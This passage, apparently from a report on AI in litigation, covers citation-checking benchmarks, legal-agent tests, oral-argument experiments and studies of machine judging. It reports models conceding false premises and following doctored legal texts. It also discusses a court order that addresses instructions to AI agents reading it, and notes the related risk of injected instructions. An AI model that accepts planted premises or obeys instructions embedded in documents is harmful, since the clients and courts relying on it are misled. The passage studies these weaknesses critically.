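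Two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders that contained hallucinations. According to Ho and Martin, one of the orders attributed invented quotations to the defendants and stated that motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded. Checking that each cited case exists would not catch a real case whose outcome is misstated. An error in an order can also do more damage than one in a brief, because the order has legal effect until someone corrects it.

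### What citation-checking software catches

Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were likely to have used language models, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by language models. They tested whether AI systems with access to legal databases and web search could find the errors.

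GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about 59% of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and about 24% of its flags were false alarms. Ordinary briefs probably have a smaller share of faulty citations than the test did. If so, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags, and a busy lawyer may start to ignore the flags.

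Most of the systems found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. If software finds exactly 80% of these in a draft with GPT-5.1's error rate, about 1.3% of the citations will still be false:

1 − (1 − 0.0657 × 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 23%

The software greatly reduces the risk of false citations, but a 20-citation brief would still have nearly a one in four chance of containing one, so someone has to open every cited case.

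The software also wrongly flagged real cases that were hard to find. The test included 132 correct citations for which CourtListener, a free database of American court records, returned no match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. These errors matter more in an atypical dispute, where the most useful authority may be an obscure decision, and a lawyer who deletes every citation the software cannot find could delete it.

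The systems catch other machines' mistakes, and they also found more than ten citation errors that human authors had made and not caught in the original briefs.

### Omissions and the Legal Agent Benchmark

All these tests start from something in the draft, so a researcher who wants to measure omissions needs an independent list of what the draft should contain. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, published such lists in its Legal Agent Benchmark. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, about 60 per task.

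In each task, an agent receives a file of documents and a short instruction like one a senior lawyer might give a junior lawyer. In one example, a client plans to buy a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and write a report for the deal team and the board. The file includes eight important contracts as well as documents that may not matter. The marking list has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

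As on Legal Research Bench, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Harvey reasons that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or force the lawyers to redo the work. That standard is sensible for a document that nobody will review, but stricter than necessary for a first draft. Some criteria also concern matters such as formatting, so an answer can fail without missing an important legal point.

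Harvey and two testing firms have each published results from private sets of tasks:

| Test | Best model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |

The first row comes from *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the second from *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the third from *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (Vals AI, 2026).

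Better models may not be the reason the pass rate quadrupled. Before the November test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If each was in a different task, 14% of the 120 tasks were previously impossible to pass. Vals AI also changed the software that runs the agents. For example, when an agent runs out of space, the software now condenses its earlier work instead of letting the attempt fail. Artificial Analysis used its own software, without Harvey's document tools, and one AI grader, while Vals AI used two.

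These choices may affect the results a lot. Claude Fable 5 came first in July with 14.2%, but the newer Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5% of the tasks in Vals AI's test. To measure progress, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same version of the test.

### Why 96% of the criteria is only 27% of the tasks

If Gemini 4 Argon met each of 60 criteria 96.3% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 10% of the tasks:

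0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

It passed 27.1% of tasks, which suggests that its errors are concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. Harvey's marking lists probably explain this. In the software example, each legal issue has between four and nine criteria, covering the facts, the seriousness of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that overlooks one contract term may therefore fail several criteria at once.

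On these figures the average answer misses about 2.2 criteria, but more than a quarter of the answers miss none. The others must therefore miss about three each:

(60 × 0.037) / (1 − 0.271) ≈ 3.0

A reviewer who finds one omission should look for others nearby, starting with the rest of that issue and the document the omitted material came from.

This calculation assumes that the private tasks have as many criteria as the public ones. If they had only about 35 each, the pass rate would be about 27% even if errors were independent. A mix of short and long lists of criteria would also raise the pass rate, because many tasks with short lists would pass.

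None of the three tests includes a score for lawyers, so it is unclear how far 27.1% falls short of ordinary practice. Many lawyers' first drafts would probably also miss at least one item on a list of 60, and law firms have senior lawyers review junior lawyers' work partly for that reason. Earlier comparisons also found gaps in careful human work, including the government's survey of unemployment laws. In a fair comparison, lawyers would work from the same files, and graders would not know whether a lawyer or an AI wrote each draft.

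Harvey's commercial interest is another reason for caution, because it benefits if law firms believe that general-purpose models need specialist software around them. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Harvey had more than 3,000 customers in September 2026. Harvey also trains its own legal model, Harvey Tenet. Outside firms ran the later tests, but Harvey still wrote the tasks and the criteria.

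The benchmark also tests for only some kinds of omission. Vals AI turned off internet access, so the agents had to find what mattered in a fixed set of documents. This did not test whether they would miss a contrary decision in a case-law database. On Legal Research Bench, where agents did have to search, they gave complete answers about half the time at best.

In later research by Harvey on briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A reviewer who checks only the citations will miss both faults, since every case in the brief may be real and accurately described.

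### Agents that revise their own work

An agent can also review its draft before a person sees it. In the May test, Grupen and colleagues compared the record of what each agent did with its result. Agents that checked a draft and then changed it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that never reviewed their draft had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model passed only 7.1% of the tasks.

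Claude Opus 4.7 corrected its own work more visibly than the other models and also scored highest, so some of the improvement credited to revision may come from the model itself. Running one model with and without a revision step would separate the two effects. The step takes little enough effort to use in the meantime.

Checking a draft with AI does not replace a human reviewer. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice.

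### Six checks on the haulier's brief

A reviewer can work through the haulier's draft in this order:

1. Does each authority exist, and do its name and reference match?
2. Do the quoted words appear in it, on the page cited?
3. Did the court decide what the draft claims it decided?
4. Is the authority still valid, and does it apply to the relevant date?
5. Is there authority against the argument?
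6. Has the draft left out an issue, a fact or a remedy?

The early checks are quick and save work later, since a reviewer who finds that a case does not exist doesn't need to look for the quotation in it. The reviewer can do the first four one citation at a time. The last two require research beyond the draft, so they are easier to skip when a deadline is close.

Software is good at checking whether a published decision exists. CourtListener's free lookup takes one citation at a time, and developers can use a version that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. If the haulier's best case is an unreported trial court decision, the lookup may not find it. The reviewer should then try the court's records or a commercial database before treating the case as invented.

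Software is also good at checking quotations, provided it has the right text. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. The haulier's brief has a less common problem, because Virginia's published version of § 8.2A-407(3) is missing words. A program that checked the quotation against the uniform version of the law would mark as correct words that Virginia's published text does not contain.

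The reviewer has to read the decision to check its holding, because an accurate quotation can still give a false impression of what the court decided. Removing a bad quotation is not enough either, because the draft's description of the case may also be wrong. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

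In the same test, GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the statements that misrepresented what a court had decided. An argument by analogy is harder to assess, because it can describe a decision accurately and still apply it too broadly. The haulier's brief might cite a decision that held a bank responsible for recommending a machine. That court did not decide what it means to "select" goods under a finance lease, but the brief may still cite the case if it makes the difference clear. Software can find the relevant passage, but the lawyer has to judge whether the comparison is fair.

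**Current validity.** A citator records how later courts have treated a decision, including whether they overruled it. Commercial citators require a subscription, but Hicks, writing for the non-profit that runs CourtListener, reports that the organisation is building a free one. The reviewer still has to interpret a citator's warning, because a later court may have rejected one part of a decision and left the useful part alone. For the haulier's statutes, the reviewer also has to confirm which 2024 amendments applied when the parties signed the lease.

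**Contrary authority.** The reviewer should search for the lessor's best case as if acting for the lessor, particularly because American lawyers must disclose binding authority that directly opposes their argument. An agent can run many searches, but it cannot prove that it has found every opposing case. A textbook or a recent appeal decision may collect the cases on both sides of a common question, but there may be no such collection on the meaning of "select", and the most damaging decision could come from another state that adopted the same uniform rule.

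**Missing issues.** The reviewer should list the issues from the client's papers before reading the draft, because a fluent draft makes the issues it covers seem like the full list. For an ordinary unpaid invoice, a firm can reuse a checklist and have software compare the draft with it. Nobody will have written one for a dispute in which the lessor helped choose the goods and delivered the purchase agreement late. An agent can suggest a checklist, but if the same model wrote the brief, both may omit the same issue.

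The lawyer's own list for the haulier would include whether the lessor supplied a statement of the warranties in another document, whether the unconditional payment clause is enforceable, and whether the haulier can revoke its acceptance. If the draft never mentions revocation, a reviewer who works only from the draft has no reason to ask whether the haulier has notified the lessor, and it may soon be too late to give notice.

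## Answering an opponent and a judge

Once the haulier's lawyer files the brief, the lessor's lawyer will look for its weakest point, and a judge may question both of them about it. A client who leaves out a fact usually does so by accident. An opponent chooses what to reveal, and how to phrase it, in order to win. In the altered trailer dispute, this could happen in several ways:

- A question can contain a false premise. The judge might ask why the haulier should escape the lease when it chose the trailers by itself, although the parties dispute exactly that.
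- A quotation can be selective. The lessor can quote the drafters' comment that a finance lessor may do more than provide money, and leave out the requirement to stay out of the selection.
- The lessor can change its position. It might first say that its staff played no part in the choice, then say that the same staff explained the warranty while recommending a model.
- A settlement demand can rest on a bluff about evidence the lessor doesn't have.
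- A careless answer can concede the case. If the haulier's lawyer agrees in court that the haulier made the choice, the judge may treat the point as settled, and an appeal court is unlikely to reopen it.

A language model could be very useful when an opponent changes position, because it can compare the new statement with every earlier letter and filing. Sycophancy makes the other tactics more dangerous, because a model that accepts what its questioner asserts may adopt the false premise, treat the bluff as real or make the concession.

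### Claude Opus 4 answers the Supreme Court's questions

In October 2024 the American lawyer Adam Unikowsky argued *Williams v. Reed* in the US Supreme Court. The case was about whether people suing over their federal civil rights must first go through a state's own procedures. In *Automating oral argument* (July 2025), Unikowsky described giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some tips on advocacy, then having it answer the questions the justices had asked him. A synthetic voice read out the answers, and he spliced them into the court's recording.

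Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. He found Claude's answers clear and responsive, and a few contained arguments he had not thought of, but he also wrote that Claude misunderstood the point of some questions. He left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, and he tidied the transcript and audio.

The experiment's main limitation was that the justices had been responding to Unikowsky, so nobody followed up on a weak answer from Claude or took advantage of a concession. The experiment showed that a model could answer a fixed list of difficult questions well, but not that it could defend a position under pressure. Unikowsky also judged the answers himself, though he published both recordings so that others could compare them. Claude may have seen the real transcript in training, since it had been public for months.

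One of Unikowsky's extra questions did put some pressure on Claude. He asked for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his case. The amendment is irrelevant to the case, and Claude was reluctant to answer. When he insisted and called it a direct order, Claude gave three reasons. Unikowsky presents this as proof of quick thinking, and few lawyers could have done it on the spot. But Claude's initial reluctance was more appropriate for a courtroom. A judge who insists may want an analogy, but the lawyer should still say that the amendment does not bear on the case.

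Ho and Martin report that Justice Elena Kagan later praised Claude's "exceptional job" on a difficult Confrontation Clause issue. That clause gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and *Williams* was a civil case. Her praise was therefore probably for a different legal analysis, so it is not evidence about this experiment.

Unikowsky expects fabricated citations to be a smaller problem at a hearing than in a brief, because lawyers are supposed to discuss the authorities already cited in the filings. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the questioner describes those authorities correctly.

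### A false holding in TikTok v. Garland

Ho and Martin repeated the experiment at Stanford with *TikTok v. Garland*, an appeal over the American law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. For one question, the government's lawyer, Daniel Tenny, had to distinguish *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. The model's first answer included arguments that Tenny made only after Judge Sri Srinivasan pressed him. The courts had decided the case long before this test, so the model may have learned some of those arguments from later opinions and commentary.

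Another question misstated the holding of *Holder*, a precedent on how far judges should defer to Congress and the president on national security. The model based its answer on that error, whereas a good advocate would have politely corrected the judge.

Ho and Martin describe one success and one failure, too few to calculate a success rate. But the failure is worrying because a lawyer can check a model's draft but has no time to check its answers during a hearing. It also shows why a good answer to an honest question is weak evidence of how a model will handle a misleading one. In a better test, retired judges would question lawyers and models live and include some false premises. The test would count how often each group corrected the premise and how often it conceded something it should have disputed.

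### Neal Katyal's predicted questions

A lawyer can also use AI before the hearing, when there is still time to check its work. Neal Katyal did this for *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on President Trump's tariffs in February 2026. Harvey built the system for him, and *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that he trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written.

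According to Law360's *Shhh, What AI?*, Katyal said the system predicted Justice Gorsuch's question about the power to tax, Justice Kavanaugh's about the difference between tariffs and embargoes, and Justice Barrett's about refunds. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* reports that he showed predicted questions next to the real ones in a TED talk and called some "almost verbatim". Harvey told Bloomberg Government that Katyal has no stake in the company and no arrangement to promote it.

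The law professor John Greil (2026) objects that Katyal did not show everything the system produced. Suppose it wrote 500 questions and one in 50 closely matched a question from the hearing. Katyal would have ten matches to show, but he would also have prepared for 490 questions that nobody asked. An experienced lawyer might have expected some of the same questions without AI, particularly one about refunds in a case about tariffs that importers had already paid. To show that the system helped, someone would have to compare its full list with one that lawyers had written before the hearing.

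Ho and Martin found two weaknesses when they had a model write questions that the judges in the TikTok case might ask. The questions were realistic enough that an audience at a judicial conference, given a real question and a generated one, was divided over which was real. But the model gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often ask about what the parties have avoided. A lawyer who practises only with such a model may be least prepared for those questions. The model's questions also did not build on one another the way a panel's questions often do.

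This preparation also depends on a record of the judge. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) argues that AI may favour wealthy litigants and lawyers who often appear before the Court, partly because there is so much public data about the justices. The haulier's lawyer is unlikely to find 25 years of transcripts for a local trial judge.

### How altered legal texts changed models' answers

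*Holder* involved a single false premise. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered the questions first without documents, then with the relevant legal texts, and finally with altered versions of those texts.

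The pressure came from documents that seemed authoritative, not from a person arguing with the model. Molfetta and colleagues had another AI model alter the documents by changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws, or by adding distracting material. The changes pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models being tested to ignore any text that seemed misleading.

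| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with true texts | Correct with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Six of the seven models scored below that on the altered texts.

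Molfetta and colleagues do not report how often individual answers changed, but the table gives a minimum. Even if Gemini 2.5 Flash kept every answer that it got right with the altered texts, the share of its answers that went from right to wrong must be at least:

97.5% − 14.0% = 83.5%

Some of this is reasonable trust rather than sycophancy. A lawyer given a doctored copy of a regulation would also get the answer wrong unless they looked up the official text. The first column is therefore a better baseline, because it shows what the model could answer from memory. Gemini got at least 56.5% of the questions right without documents but wrong with altered ones. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but in many cases the model seems to have followed the document despite having knowledge that contradicted it.

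GPT-OSS 20B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly when all the text it was given was true, but only 35.7% when Molfetta and colleagues altered a fifth of that text. An opponent who misquotes one clause of a long contract could mislead an AI in the same way.

Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more easily misled, but the table offers little support for this within a single model family. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same with altered texts, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one.

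All seven models are now old or small, and none could search. An agent that fetched the official text of every provision the other side quoted would avoid many of these errors. Searching would not help with a private document that only the opponent holds. It would also be too slow to catch a false premise in a judge's question, unless the lawyer had already prepared notes on what each important case decided.

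### Huffman v. U.S. Steel

The first detailed judicial criticism of a lawyer for relying on AI to answer a judge's questions may have come in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, in which a worker accused the company of retaliating against him over his disability. At a hearing in Illinois in November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked the worker's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, a question, and he paused to type on his phone. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he said he was writing notes into a system that pulled up his record. The judge gave him time, and he then read most of his answer from the screen.

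He did the same with later questions. Rosenstengel asked if he was using AI, and he said he was. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it. Some replies took 20 to 30 seconds, according to Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026). Unikowsky had listed speed as one of AI's main advantages at a hearing, but a lawyer who uses a chatbot this way still has to type the question and read the answer.

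In the order of 30 November, Rosenstengel objected that Applewhite was using AI for the argument itself and not just to search the record faster. She did not say that the answers were wrong, but she saw no sign that he considered whether an answer was accurate or helped his client. Even a true answer can concede something the client needs. She also wrote that relying on AI undermines the live exchange between lawyer and judge, and that no chatbot has a licence to practise law.

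Rosenstengel called Applewhite capable and imposed no sanction. She said her reasons for dismissing the worker's case had nothing to do with AI, so the ruling does not show whether the chatbot harmed him. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that Applewhite told Reuters he had used AI responsibly. He said the system was closed off from the internet, drew on ten years of his own records and made him a better lawyer. His defense answers a concern about invented sources better than it answers Rosenstengel's objection that he did not stop to judge what he was reading.

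Rosenstengel's new rule forbids lawyers and self-represented litigants to use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026). The wording seems to cover even searching the record for a page, although her criticism was mainly about argument. But another Illinois judge, in Madison County, allows AI in hearings and depositions on certain conditions, including that every party consents to the specific tool, according to Libbra and Shoaff in *Fake Law, Real Trouble*.

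Rosenstengel's order includes a request that AI agents caution users who may be lawyers in court. In *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (Reason, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh thought it unclear whether this would affect any program. It could do so only if an agent read the order and treated the request as an instruction. Developers generally try to stop agents from obeying instructions found in documents, because an opponent could hide instructions there too.

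### Settlement and cross-examination

Most lawsuits settle, so skill in negotiation matters more often than skill at a hearing. There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model negotiates a settlement against a lawyer who may be bluffing. There also seems to be none in which a model cross-examines a live witness, or in which researchers compare lawyers' cross-examinations with and without a model's help. The oral-argument experiments are a poor substitute because a judge asks questions openly, while a lawyer negotiating a settlement keeps the lowest acceptable offer private.

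The trailer dispute shows what a model could get wrong. Suppose the court will award the lessor either the remaining $237,600 or nothing, and the lessor has a 70% chance of winning. Each side would spend $20,000 on a trial and could not recover it. On average, going to trial would cost the haulier:

0.70 × $237,600 + $20,000 = $186,320

If the haulier cares only about the average cost, it should therefore settle for anything less than $186,320. Suppose the lessor then writes, without providing evidence, that it has a signed receipt, dated before the lease, for a full statement of the warranties. If the haulier's AI treats this claim as true and raises the lessor's chance of winning to 95%, the most it will recommend paying rises by $59,400 to $245,720.

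The haulier's lawyer should ask to see the receipt before changing the estimate. If the lessor refuses, the receipt probably doesn't exist, though the lessor may have another reason. The lawyer shouldn't treat every claim as a bluff either, because a haulier that ignores a real receipt may reject a good offer and lose at trial. A useful experiment would include true claims as well as bluffs, and check whether the model revealed the most its client would pay.

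Cross-examination requires similar judgement under more time pressure. A lawyer who notices an inconsistency has to decide whether to press the witness, who may then explain it away, or to stop and point it out to the judge later. A model could prepare by comparing the witness's statement with the documents, but it is unknown whether it could choose the right moment to stop.

A London case shows how live assistance can corrupt testimony, although AI may not have been involved. In *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, a witness, Jakstys, wore smart glasses during cross-examination. After he took them off, a voice came from his phone. He later said the voice was ChatGPT, but the phone showed repeated calls to one number that morning, Gizmodo reports. The judge concluded that someone had been coaching him and rejected his evidence entirely, according to Ashurst's *The wrong type of legal spectacles*.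 Cross-examination is meant to test what the witness knows, so even accurate help with the answers defeats its purpose.

### Whether an opponent corrects errors or exploits them

A supporter of legal AI could argue that litigation is a relatively safe use of it, because each side has a strong reason to find the other's mistakes. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, for example, the defendants spotted the fabricated quotations.

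*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, shows that this protection can fail even when both sides have lawyers. One side used AI for research, and the other used it to draft a brief. Together they cited six cases that did not exist, four from one side and two from the other, according to Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time* (2026). The court seems to have discovered this itself when it could not find the cases, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

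On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock, who had already cancelled the trial, removed all four lawyers and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI* reports the lawyer Rob Freund's remark that the two clients were in effect paying for ChatGPT to argue against itself. The errors came to light before judgment, but both clients still had to find new lawyers and wait longer for a result.

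An opponent also has no reason to correct a mistake that helps its own side. The lessor's lawyer will point out an invented case in the haulier's brief, but will say nothing if the brief omits the haulier's possible right to revoke acceptance, or if the haulier's AI concedes that the haulier alone chose the trailers. The duty to disclose opposing authority doesn't include supplying the other side's missing arguments. Opposition is therefore a reasonable check on false support for an argument, but a poor one on omissions and needless concessions.

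Self-represented litigants are the most exposed, because they may not recognise errors in their own filings or their opponent's. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that a judge in a Connecticut wage case fined a lawyer $500 for false AI-generated citations, partly because they could have misled an opponent who had no lawyer. A litigant in that position might ask a chatbot about the lawyer's brief, but a sycophantic model could accept the false citations too.

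But these litigants may have the most to gain from AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes a Californian without a lawyer who used AI tools to overturn a $55,000 judgment on appeal. That one success shows that an opponent cannot always exploit the difference. Unikowsky argues that if AI raised weak and strong advocates to the same level, results would depend more on the law and less on who had the better lawyer.

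He proposes a trial rule that would let only self-represented litigants use AI at oral argument, with an instruction not to cite any case not in the briefs. That instruction would reduce citations to invented cases but would not stop a model from accepting a false account of a real one. The court could also require the judge or the opposing lawyer to give a page reference for any holding they put to the litigant, so the model could check it.

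Courts have so far been less welcoming. In March 2025, New York appeal judges stopped a video in which an AI avatar had begun to argue for Jerome Dewald, who had no lawyer. Fortune (2025) reports that one judge objected because Dewald had not told the court about the avatar when he applied to show a video. Rosenstengel's rule is stricter, since it would apply even if the litigant disclosed the AI. The rule is the same for both sides but affects them unequally, because a lawyer can prepare with AI beforehand and then answer from their own knowledge of the law, while a litigant without that knowledge may be unable to answer a question that the AI did not predict.

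## Deciding the dispute by machine

A language model can write a ruling on the trailer dispute in minutes, but it is hard to tell whether the ruling is good. Some of the best evidence comes from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher. They gave language models two cases that American federal judges had already decided in experiments.

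### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal based on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff and supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. The appeal depended on whether a person who helps such an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if the help is specifically directed towards them.

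In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had given 31 judges four versions of this case. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent in the file either required specific direction, which supported reversing the conviction, or did not require it. The judges could reject the precedent, but it was legally relevant, unlike the defendant's character.

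Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times. The file was too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. They also compared GPT-4o with 91 law students from a later study by Spamann and Klöhn. The table shows the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
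|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The first row accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported the conviction, most judges reversed it, while GPT-4o always upheld it. Posner and Saran therefore call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides by the stated law without regard to sympathy or consequences.

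The other rows make that label less convincing. When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time, more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suggest the model may favour upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. The judges' percentages are also imprecise, since each comes from only about eight people.

Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings, and 24 of the 100 decisions changed. The overall pattern stayed the same, but a real defendant would receive only one of those decisions.

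Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When told that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. They then gave it a 1949 article in which Lon Fuller imagined five judges with conflicting philosophies. GPT-4o predicted that the five would disagree about the war-crimes case, but when told to adopt each philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. Sympathy affected its answers only when it played a legal scholar reviewing the trial court. Even then, by their account, it was harsher on the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

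### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life are worth $750,000. Nebraska law allows her the full amount, but Kansas law, as it stood at the time, limits her to $250,000. The accident happens in one of these states, and both people live in the other. The friend then moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where she sues him.

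In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 judges 50 minutes each to decide one of eight versions of a dispute over an accident. The court has to choose which state's law applies. Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. They also varied which of the two was more sympathetic.

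In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 25 times on each version of the dispute, and it chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy had no detectable effect on the choices of GPT-5 or the judges.

These two percentages count different things. The 100% comes from one model answering eight versions of one problem repeatedly. As Posner and Saran accept, this is more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges. It shows that GPT-5 was consistent on this problem, but it does not estimate how often the model would be right about other choice-of-law problems. The 52% comes from one answer per judge, and most of the judges had the South Dakota standard:

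| Law the court had to apply | Judges who gave the expected answer | GPT-5 runs with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |

With only thirteen judges, the true rate under Wyoming's rule could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 92%. The South Dakota figure has a more basic problem. A court applying that state's standard considers where the injury and the careless driving occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Posner and Saran doubt that this always leads to the law of the shared home state. If they are right, some of the judges counted as wrong disagreed with the experiment's designers but did not misapply the standard.

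GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but older and weaker models did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent without applying the governing rule.

### Whether the judges made mistakes or did justice

Supporters of AI judging can point out that many of the judges' departures from the expected answer were plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from it in South Dakota, 14 reasoned that the two people lived in different states. They counted a move made after the accident, although the test depends on where people lived when it happened. In the war-crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their recorded decision. These judges had about an hour and no clerks or colleagues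 to consult, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes in court.

The main opposing argument comes from legal realists, who hold that judges also decide on moral and practical grounds. They argue that a judge who departs from a rule can prevent a result nobody wanted. This matters most in atypical disputes, where rules are most likely to produce such results.

The accident experiment gives this argument some support. When the expected answer limited the woman's damages, 19 of 28 judges departed from it, compared with 10 of 33 when it gave her full compensation. Two Wyoming judges openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the limit. Their discomfort with it was not unusual, since the Kansas Supreme Court struck the limit down as unconstitutional in 2019, soon after the judges took part. But concern for the injured woman cannot explain the ten departures that would have cost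 her $500,000. Posner and Saran consider dislike of the limit a plausible but unproven explanation.

Sympathy is harder to defend when the legal question is the same for everyone. Researchers writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describe an experiment in which judges considered a jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate. The judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when a student arrested at a protest challenged it than when a man arrested for a violent crime did, even though they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates. A judge influenced in this way is choosing a general rule because of one person's character, rather than adapting a general rule to an unusual case.

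Posner also argues against treating formalism as better judging. GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, so if it was a better judge than the professional judges, the students were too, and few people would want students on the bench. But experienced judges may be much better than students at assessing witnesses and running a trial and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's character, so the comparison does not show which group decided this appeal better.

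The realist argument is much stronger when judges depart from a rule openly than when they hide the departure. The two Wyoming judges who cited public policy gave a reason that an appeal court could accept or reject. If a judge is moved by sympathy but writes only about precedent, the appeal court cannot review the real reason for the decision.

### Whether these experiments test hard cases

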